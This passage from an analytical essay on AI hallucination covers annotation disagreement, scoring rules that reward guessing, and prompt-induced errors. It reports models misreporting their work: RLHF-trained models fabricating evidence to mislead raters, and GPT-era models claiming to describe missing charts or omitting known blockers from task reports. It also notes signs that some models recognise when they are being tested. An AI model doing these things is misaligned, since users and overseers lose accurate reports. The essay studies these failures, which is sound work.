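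A reader's comment on a blog post by the computer scientist Ehud Reiter gives a medical example. If a summary adds that a patient depends on insulin, that is a sound inference when the patient's notes mention type 1 diabetes, but when they mention type 2, it is unsupported unless something else in the notes confirms it. An annotator without medical knowledge could easily treat the two cases alike.

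Hedged claims are even harder to judge. Mickus and colleagues want models to express doubt, so the main text of their paper states that annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". The instructions the annotators received are narrower. They were to leave the hedging phrase unmarked but judge whether the picture supports the claim that follows it. On a generous reading of the main text, "It looks like a beach in Thailand" contains no hallucination, but an annotator following the instructions would probably mark "Thailand". Training a model to hedge more could therefore lower its hallucination rate under the first rule and leave it unchanged under the second.

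### How far annotators agree

Even with shared rules, the annotators often disagreed about whether an answer contained a hallucination at all. Mickus and colleagues measure this with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for agreement. For a yes-or-no judgement, their formula reduces to

$$\alpha = 1-2D$$

where $D$ is the share of paired judgements that differ. Annotators who tossed coins would disagree half the time and score 0, and annotators who always agreed would score 1. The last column below converts the scores back into the share of pairs that agreed:

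| How the answers were obtained | $\alpha$ | Pairs giving the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the models' answers | 0.41 | about 70% |
| Models' answers selected with an automatic judge | 0.46 | 73% |
| Answers written by people | 0.57 | about 78% |

The people who wrote false answers had instructions to include a single kind of mistake that an annotator could find without searching the web, which partly explains the higher agreement on those answers. Models' own errors may be of several kinds or need a web search to find, so the random sample is the best guide to how people label them.

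Agreement was also higher for answers from Gemma 3 (0.50) than for those from Qwen3-VL (0.30), and across languages it ranged from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese. Each language had its own annotators, so the differences between languages may come from the annotators as much as from the languages. A small difference between two models' hallucination rates means little if different groups labelled their answers.

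Annotators can agree that an answer is wrong and still count its errors differently. In one published example, a model had to say what a black sheep in a photograph was doing, and answered that it was grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked the answer as containing an invention, but one marked four separate passages, another marked two, and the third marked the whole answer. Counting hallucinations per answer would therefore give four, two or one for the same text, depending on the annotator. The annotators had instructions to mark as few characters as possible, but with room for judgement.

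Mickus and colleagues cite earlier annotation projects that had the same difficulties. In one from 2024, annotators disagreed about what counted as a hallucination, and in others from 2025 and 2026, they disagreed about where a hallucination began and ended. Annotators' expertise explains some of this disagreement, but in SHEEP the same annotators agreed more on some kinds of answer than on others, so the kind of answer must also matter.

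Using a model to label the answers does not settle these disagreements. Mickus and colleagues had the largest version of Gemma 3 assign each answer one of six labels: four specific kinds of error, "other", or no hallucination. They counted a label as correct if at least one of the three annotators had chosen it. Even by this lenient standard, Gemma labelled only 46% to 57% of the models' answers correctly, depending on which model had written them, and 66% of those written by people. It also found fewer hallucinations in its own answers than in those of other models. This could be bias toward its own answers, but Gemma was also much larger than the other four models and may have made fewer mistakes.

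### Errors that matter and truths that mislead

A yes-or-no label also does not show how much harm an error could do. In a September 2025 blog post, *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter gives the example of a program that summarises medical consultations. If the summary wrongly states that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong treatment, but the same error about the patient's wife will probably not affect the patient's care. Reiter concludes that a system with more hallucinations can be preferable if fewer of them are damaging.

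A small invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. System A makes ten minor errors. System B makes one minor error and three critical ones. By a simple count, B is better, with four errors to A's ten. If a critical error counts as much as $w$ minor ones, the totals are

$$A = 10, \qquad B = 1+3w$$

and A is better whenever $w$ is greater than 3. Someone has to choose $w$, and a hospital and a travel company would have good reason to choose differently.

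An annotator can sometimes identify an error without knowing the facts. One of Reiter's examples is a summary that includes both "no family history of bowel issues" and a statement that the patient's father had colon cancer. One of the two must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Annotators required to check each sentence against the truth would miss this error whenever the truth was unavailable.

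Other cases depend on what a word means. Readers disagreed about whether a statement about a basketball team's "frontcourt" was false, because some took the word to cover three players and others two. Tourist information that describes an attraction 10 km away as "close" may be fine for a driver but wrong for someone on foot. The two dates for the Tarnbeck bridge also fitted different meanings of "opened".

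A sentence can also be true and still leave the reader with a false belief. A basketball report stated that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would count any statement that misleads readers as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. This definition covers the sentence about Thomas, though a program that checked each number against the score sheet would accept it. But it also makes the label depend on the reader, since a fan who knew both teams would not be misled.

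*From Hallucination to Reliability* uses a more stable standard, which is how a community normally interprets outputs of that kind. Its example is a website that generates realistic pictures of cats that do not exist. People normally take a photograph to show a particular animal, so by that convention the pictures misrepresent the world, even to a visitor who knows they are synthetic. This is compatible with Reiter's view that misleading a reader is enough to make a statement a hallucination, because the paper holds only that an output can be a hallucination without misleading anybody. The conventional standard works well for photographs and protein structures, where experts share a way of reading the output, but it helps less with the word "close", which has no such convention.

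### Pictures that only look like illusions

The expected answer is sometimes misleading. In a well-known optical illusion, two circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by large circles looks smaller than the one surrounded by small circles. In *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman gave vision-language models pictures that resembled famous illusions but weren't illusions. In one, the two circles really were different sizes. Others showed lines that really were crooked, or an ordinary duck instead of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Many models of the time treated these pictures as illusions.

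The cause is probably at the model level. Texts about the original figure nearly always explain that the circles are equal, so the familiar answer is very probable whatever the new picture shows, much like the fork that a model adds to a plate and a knife. But a grader who recognises the figure and remembers the explanation may mark "they are the same size" as correct without measuring the circles. The answer also sounds expert because it appears to correct for an illusion.

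More recent tests use photographs in the same way. Some of the pictures in SHEEP show unusual things, such as three-legged cats and a boat that serves as an ambulance. The instructions for the people who wrote false answers warn that models may describe what is most probable instead of what is in the picture, for example by giving such a cat four legs. An annotator who glances at the cat and reads "four legs" could miss the error because they also expect cats to have four legs. Missing it wouldn't change the model's mistake, but a developer who trained on that annotator's verdicts would be rewarding it.

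## Observer level: tests and raters that reward guessing

The scores given to a model's answers can affect later models. Training can make high-scoring answers more probable and the rest less probable. Developers also build several versions of a model, test them and keep the one that scores best. In both cases, if "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, the resulting model will tend to guess.

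Suppose two versions of a chatbot each know the answers to 60 of 100 test questions. Version A says "I don't know" to the other 40. Version B guesses and gets 4 of them right. Version B scores higher on accuracy, 64 to 60, so the developer releases it, even though it gave 36 false answers and version A gave none. Kalai and colleagues use a similar comparison to explain why hallucinations survive the later stages of training, which are partly meant to remove them. In the 2026 version, they add that test scores also guide developers' choices of data, architecture and training methods.

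### When a guess pays

The same incentive applies in training. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question with probability $q$ and otherwise says "I don't know". Its answers are right with probability $p$. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the average score is $qp$. This rises with $q$ whenever $p$ is above zero, so training for a higher score pushes the model towards always answering, even when it is guessing someone's birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

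Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice on any test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Declining always scores zero, and at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

Their remedy is to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Declining still scores 0, and the average score for answering becomes

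$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 points for answering under the usual rule, but $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$ under the new one. Other thresholds give these results for the same model:

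| Threshold | Cost of an error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

Examiners have long used such penalties, for instance in Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, and they tell candidates the rule beforehand. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to do the same for models by stating the penalty in the question. They call this an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. If the penalty isn't stated, a model has no basis for adjusting how cautiously it answers.

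### How popular tests score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that feature prominently in public rankings and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions). Each question on MMLU-Pro, another of the benchmarks, has ten options, so a blind guess earns a tenth of a point on average.

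The tenth is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one that contains hallucinations.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some fit the argument better than others. For example, a software repair that fails its tests is a hallucination only if the model presents it as working. On some less prominent tests, "I don't know" can be a correct answer. In one test of social bias, the model reads about a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and has to say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. But the best-known rankings include few such tests.

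Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong but stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

Two OpenAI models show how much an accuracy score can hide. Kalai and colleagues gave o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini the 4,326 short factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA. They asked the questions first without any scoring rule, and then with the instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

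| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a rule, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56. Only about one in ten of its extra guesses was right, so declining those questions had been reasonable.

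The two models therefore differ much more in their tendency to answer than in their knowledge. This difference does not show that rankings caused o4-mini to guess, because Kalai and colleagues do not trace how either model was trained or chosen.

### Raters with three minutes to decide

A factual benchmark has an answer key. When developers train a model on human ratings instead, the reward depends on what the raters believe, so a convincing wrong answer can earn it.

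*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two language models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and could run their own tests on the programs.

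They trained the first model in two ways, each with rewards from a different network. One network had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train such a network, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated how raters had checked programs in a pilot study.

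| Source of the reward | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. After training on judgements of similar arguments, the model misled raters so often that their accuracy was worse than chance. Carelessness does not explain this, because the raters used the full three minutes for answers from both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

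Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which made errors harder to find by reading. One of its wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the rater could easily find its mistake.

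Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of approval. These models answered correctly more often and, when they were wrong, misled raters far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than the training method in general, caused the problem.

The question-answering model always had to choose an option, so the experiment shows that approval can reward persuasive falsehoods, but not that it rewards guessing over declining to answer. The programming reward only imitated human judgement. Both models are small and old by current standards.

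Training on ratings can also reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which this training made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can often recognise such errors, but Wen and colleagues' raters had little time to check a long passage or a difficult program.

Ratings are probably not where the tendency begins, because the neurons that Gao and colleagues linked to compliance seem to form during pretraining.

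### First on accuracy, far from first on hallucination rate

Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, the questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining costs nothing. An error therefore costs as much as a right answer earns, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The company also reports a hallucination rate:

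$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

This is the number of wrong answers as a share of the responses that were not fully right, not as a share of all questions.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get fully right, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. When they did not give a fully right answer, they nearly always declined or gave a partly right one. No OpenAI model, including GPT-6.2 Astra, is in the top three on any of these measures.

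The size of the penalty for wrong answers can determine which model ranks higher. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it cannot have answered more than about 4% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.2 holds the top three places on net score at different settings, the lowest with 64 points, so Carbon's accuracy cannot be much above 65%. If it were 60%, Carbon would have answered about 1.6% of the questions wrongly. Fable 5.2 would then score 67 to Carbon's 58 or so if each error deducted one point, but 43 to about 55 if each error deducted three.

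Earlier editions of the ranking show the same gap between accuracy and hallucination rate. The table gives the accuracy leader in two of them, as reported by Artificial Analysis and, in a later edition, by Artificial Analysis, followed by the current leader. The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and net score:

| Accuracy leader | Right | Net score | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
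|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 got more questions right than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 but came third on net score, behind Gemini with 33 and Claude with 26. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had lower accuracy than Fable 5.1 but a higher net score, 44 to 43, so it must have given fewer wrong answers.

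From GPT-5.5 to Fable 5.2, the share of wrong answers fell by about two-thirds, but the hallucination rate fell by only a third. The hallucination rate's denominator shrinks as a model gets more questions right, and the questions it still misses may be the hardest ones. The comparison is approximate because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Even so, progress has been fast. The best models scored only slightly above 0 when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025.

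### Errors that remain when declining pays

Rewarding "I don't know" does not remove every reason for a wrong answer. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in each question. When the rule deducted one point for an error, stating it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini and Claude improved less.

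The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

A threshold helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose 0.6 points on average. The high-certainty errors that *HACK* describes are an extreme case. No scoring rule can make a model decline unless something in the network distinguishes its likely errors from its right answers.

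However, the experiment changed only the instructions. Training a model with such penalties might improve its estimates of how likely it is to be right, but this test does not show by how much.

### Right answers lost to caution

A more cautious model also withholds some answers that would have been right. In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined. Without a stated scoring rule, the results were as follows, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores:

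| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. For Gemini, it reduced right answers by 10 percentage points and wrong answers by 19, so it raises the score if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about half a point. This threshold is lower for the other three models.

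Kalai and colleagues report that with the rule stated in the question, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty, including zero. But at zero penalty they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. The improvement at zero therefore shows that a second attempt can help accuracy, but it isn't evidence that caution can.

Ranking models by hallucination rate alone can reward excessive caution. In the current ranking, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, the lowest after the two versions of Gemini 4. In the edition that Fable 5.1 led on accuracy, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, but also a net score of 0. In OpenAI's summary of their argument, Kalai and colleagues note that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its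 limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to judge whether it is enough to answer.

A test that counts every refusal as a failure can understate what a model knows, because models refuse for reasons other than doubt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing company Vals AI handled refusals by Claude Fable 5 that stemmed from Anthropic's protective policies. Accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA was 93.18% when Vals AI passed the refused questions to an older Claude model, and 55.56% when it counted the refusals as failures. The lower figure is a poor measure of how well Fable 5 knows science or judges its own uncertainty.

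A model can also give an imprecise answer rather than an exact one or none. When asked for a date, it could answer "sometime in autumn", which is useful if true. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing responses into right, wrong and declined leaves out such answers.

### The judge and the training

One could equally treat tests and raters that reward guessing as part of training, which belongs to the model level. In their summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", although most encourage guessing. On their account, the errors begin in pretraining, and grading helps them persist. A score affects a model only if a developer trains on it or uses it to make a choice.

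The observer deserves a separate level if changing the judge, with the training method held fixed, changes how the model behaves. Wen and colleagues came close to testing this when they replaced approval with true correctness. The models misled raters at a different rate, which suggests that the standard of judgement matters in its own right. The change still worked by altering the weights, so an investigator who looked only inside the finished network would find a model-level cause.

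The two are easier to tell apart when a developer uses a test to choose which version to release. In the example of the two chatbots, the test may have played no part in training either version. Version B guesses because of how the developer trained it, but it reaches the public because it scored 64 points on the test and version A scored 60.

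## Input level: questions about missing images and false premises

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) describes a test using CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI removed every chart and put the questions to its models anyway. The o3 model gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, while its successor, GPT-5, did so 9% of the time.

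A missing chart is a clear input-level fault, since no model can read a value off a chart it never received. But GPT-5 received the same incomplete prompts as o3 and rarely answered as if the chart were there, so the missing chart can't fully explain o3's answers.

### A missing chart, a broken tool and a missing file

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes how the developers reduced the rate. Earlier models had invented answers when an image was unavailable or a web-browsing tool failed. The developers recreated these situations in training. They deleted important content from users' requests, disabled tools or made them return error codes, and set programming tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove. They then rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not do what the user had asked. Three of their tests closely resemble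 this training:

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart removed from the question | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Programming task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI calls these responses deceptive, meaning they misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, which is not quite the same as hallucination. A model might note in its reasoning that the chart is missing and describe one anyway, or it might never detect that it is missing. The percentages don't distinguish these cases, and in both the user gets a description of a chart that doesn't exist. OpenAI's explanation is that training can reward overconfident answers, which would make this partly an observer-level problem.

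A later study gave GPT-5.1 questions about pictures without the pictures. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the model scored higher when the prompt didn't mention the missing image than when the researchers told it to guess. Apparently the wording of a question can contain enough clues for a model to find the answer. The researchers conclude that current benchmarks cannot show whether a model used the picture. The model's written reasoning cannot show this either, because the model can describe an imaginary picture as readily as a real one. An answer given without the picture is unsupported even when it is right, so a benchmark that checks only the answer would miss the hallucination.

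Newer models still mishandle missing material, sometimes by not reporting that it is missing. In November 2026, OpenAI announced two models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and the highlights discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) refer to "known obstacles", so the models had encountered the problem and left it out of their reports. Such an omission is a hallucination only if the report presents the work as complete, or as based on a file that the model never opened.

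Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. It is harder to estimate how often they occur in ordinary use. Mowshowitz also lists the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was in a test. If a model reports obstacles more carefully in tests, the measured omission rates are lower than those in ordinary use.

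### Four waterlilies in a picture of three

A prompt can also contradict a picture that does contain the right answer. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies this with counting tasks on three models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. The researchers first asked each model how many objects a picture contained, and kept only the pictures for which its count was correct. Then they asked it to describe $N+k$ objects "in the image", where $N$ was the true number and $k$ ranged from 1 to 5. For a photograph of three waterlilies, the prompt might be "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image". An answer counted as a hallucination if it accepted the false number, and some answers described the non-existent flowers in detail.

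When the picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They still accepted the prompt's false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they accepted it in up to 80% to 90% of cases, and how far off it was hardly mattered. For example, a model given a picture of nine cats and a prompt that mentioned 59 would describe 59 cats.

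The researchers suspected that the models followed the prompt when they were unsure of their own count. When the question was neutral, the probability of the correct number was high for up to four objects and fell from five onwards. Across individual pictures, the correlation between this probability and following the prompt was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. Squared, these correlations mean that uncertainty accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation, and almost none in LLaVA-OneVision.

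Some deference to the user would be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users state the right count 90% of the time and a count that is one too high 5% of the time. A user's number then multiplies the odds in its favour, compared with the number just below it, by 0.9/0.05, or 18. A model that gives three flowers a probability of 98% and four a probability of 1% should stick with three, because the odds for four are only

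$$18\times\frac{0.01}{0.98}\approx 0.18$$

If the model gives nine cats a probability of 60% and ten cats 15%, the odds for ten over nine after a user mentions ten are $18\times 0.15/0.60=4.5$, so it should accept the user's count. This matches the difference between small and large counts. It does not explain the case of 59 cats, since a model that had used the image of nine cats would give 59 practically no chance.

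To find out what carries the false number into the answer, the researchers disabled attention heads one at a time. They replaced each head's output with its average, which removes the information about the particular prompt, and checked how often the model switched from the false number to the true one. They then disabled the most influential heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. For comparison, they disabled equally many random heads from the same layers:

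| Model | Result | All heads active | Random heads disabled | Influential heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | False number | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% |
| | True number | 45.7% | 48.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | False number | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% |
| | True number | 37.7% | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | False number | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% |
| | True number | 30.5% | 34.0% | 70.9% |

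The effect is large and specific to these heads. But part of the fall in false numbers came from answers that gave neither the false number nor the correct one, whose share rose from 6% to 26% in Qwen2-VL. These answers avoid repeating the user's mistake but do not correct it.

Many of the influential heads are in the first layers of the language model, so the false number probably enters the computation before the network has combined much of the text with the picture. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision use different visual encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share their two most influential heads and five of their top ten. This is good evidence that the copying comes from the language model rather than the visual encoder. The prompt's wording also affects how the model writes the number. Janus-Pro used a digit, as the prompts did, in 44% of its answers, and nearly all of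 those answers were wrong. After the researchers disabled the heads, it used a digit in only 3%.

The researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on counting, so they checked whether the same heads affected answers about colour. They asked the models to describe objects but gave the wrong colour in the prompt, such as a purple banana when the banana in the picture was yellow. Disabling the heads reduced the share of answers that accepted the false colour from 99% to 5% for LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% for Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% for Janus-Pro. The heads therefore seem to copy descriptions from the prompt in general, though other parts of Janus-Pro clearly also contribute to its accepting false colours.

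Disabling the heads had few side effects on other tests. Qwen2-VL's accuracy at repeating a sentence on request fell from 100% to 96%. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a photograph, accuracy stayed the same for LLaVA-OneVision and rose by one point for the other two models. So disabling the heads does little to stop models from adding objects out of habit, such as the fork beside the knife, and the two kinds of error probably have largely different mechanisms.

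The study covers only medium-sized models. Disabling a head can also change what later parts of the network do, and the researchers did not trace those changes. They found no readable pattern in what the heads attend to, so the evidence that the heads copy comes from the models' answers. After the intervention, attention to the picture rose by up to 12 percentage points in one layer of LLaVA-OneVision, but by at most 5 points in one of the other two models and 4 in the other.

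### Demands for an answer and questions inside the picture

Those prompts state the false count as plain information. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead varied how much pressure the prompt put on the model to answer. They built Ghost-100, a collection of 600 artificial images in six categories. Each image lacks the detail the question asks about, such as the hands of a clock or legible text on an access card. The right response is always to decline or express doubt.

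They asked about every image in five ways. The mildest prompt only invites the model to observe, the second makes a request, and the third assigns a task. The fourth imposes a strict answer format, and the fifth is a hostile command that forbids refusal. Three models (MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) gave 9,000 responses in total. People judged whether each response was a hallucination, and GPT-4o-mini, without seeing the image, rated how serious it was from 1 to 5.

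As the prompts became more insistent, the hallucination rate in all three models fell at some higher level of pressure, but at different levels, and not every model kept the lower rate under the most hostile prompt. In one example, a model's response to the mildest prompt was that it could not read the access card. Its responses became more confident at the second and third levels. At the fourth it produced a complete, invented card number in the required format, and at the fifth it refused.

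Hong and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models refuse hostile prompts but leaves them vulnerable to polite, rigid ones. The result is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, because every image in Ghost-100 lacks the crucial detail. A model that refuses because of the tone therefore gets the same score as one that notices the illegible text. Adding readable cards would distinguish the two, because a model reacting only to the tone would refuse to read those too. The correct labels also come from the instructions to the image generator. If the generator drew hands on a clock despite its instructions, a model that told the time correctly could be marked as hallucinating unless an annotator noticed.

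The place where a question appears can matter as much as its wording. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *What Color Is the Text?*, adapted the Stroop test from psychology, in which people see a word such as "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink. In the standard version, the picture contained only the coloured word, and the prompt asked "What color is the text?" In the other version, the same question stood in black letters inside the picture, and the prompt told the model to answer it. The table gives the share of answers that named the written word instead of the ink, for pairs of relatively similar colours:

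| Model | Question in the prompt | Question in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 34.5% | 53.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 1.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0% | 78.5% |
| Qianfan-VL-8B | 11.0% | 83.5% |

All 16 models that Zhao and colleagues tested named the written word instead of its colour more often when the question was in the picture. Flipping the word or covering part of it reduced these errors, which suggests that the errors came from reading the word. A prompt that warned the models about this mistake reduced the errors by up to 91%.

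The test is hard because it uses 59 colour names, and overall the models named the exact colour only 6.3% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the names into 11 basic colours, accuracy rose to 38.4%, and the models still gave the written word in 21.6% of cases. To check that the models could see the colours, Zhao and colleagues also looked only at pictures for which a model had named the exact colour in the standard version. When the question was in the picture, the models gave the written word 51.9% of the time on this subset. This estimate is based on 14 to 23 pictures for each of five models at each level of difficulty, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 35.4% to 66.8%. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's new answers were neither the correct colour nor the written word, so its earlier correct answers may have been partly luck.

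Zhao and colleagues argue that the question is not ambiguous, since the models answered it without much trouble in the standard version. But moving it into the picture creates an ambiguity, because the picture then contains two pieces of text. A model that took "the text" to mean the question, which is in black, could reasonably answer "black". That answer would count as an error, but not as naming the written word, so the ambiguity doesn't explain the main result.

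### Ambiguity and false premises without pictures

Text-only questions can have similar flaws. "In what year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize?" is ambiguous because she won two, in 1903 and 1911. "Why did Albert Einstein's theory of relativity win him the Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, since he received the prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect.

The two questions lead to different kinds of error. "1903" is a correct answer to one reading of the first question, but the user may not learn of the second prize. A model can avoid this by giving both years. To answer the second question directly, a model would have to invent a reason for something that did not happen, so it must reject the premise to avoid stating a falsehood.

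OpenAI tested GPT-5 and o3 on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. GPT-5 answered 47% of the questions it should have declined, and o3 answered 56% (abstention recall of 0.53 and 0.44). These figures don't show how often the models decline good questions. They also combine several kinds of defect, so the error rate for false premises alone could be higher or lower.

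The improvement is small compared with the fall from 87% to 9% for missing charts. The most likely reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed, and a prompt that refers to an absent chart has an obvious gap. The question about Einstein has no such gap, so a model can recognise the false premise only by recalling what the prize was for and comparing that with the question. The two results use different measures and can't be compared exactly, but the contrast suggests that a model can learn to report missing attachments without becoming much better at checking premises.

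Ambiguous requests may have become less of a problem since then. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as better than earlier models at filling routine gaps from context and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions when the stakes are low and waits when they are high. Those assumptions could mislead users if the model doesn't mention them. OpenAI still tests for the older failures. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests with a broken search tool and tests of deception in programming.

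### The prompt as trigger and the model's failure to check

In each of these experiments, researchers changed the input and errors became more or less common, so by an ordinary test for causes, the input is a cause of the errors. By the same test, the model is also a cause in the counting experiment. The researchers had discarded the pictures that Qwen2-VL miscounted under the neutral question, so it made no errors on the rest with that question. The misleading prompt raised the rate of false numbers to 56.5%. Disabling three attention heads then lowered it to 3.2%, although the prompt was still misleading.

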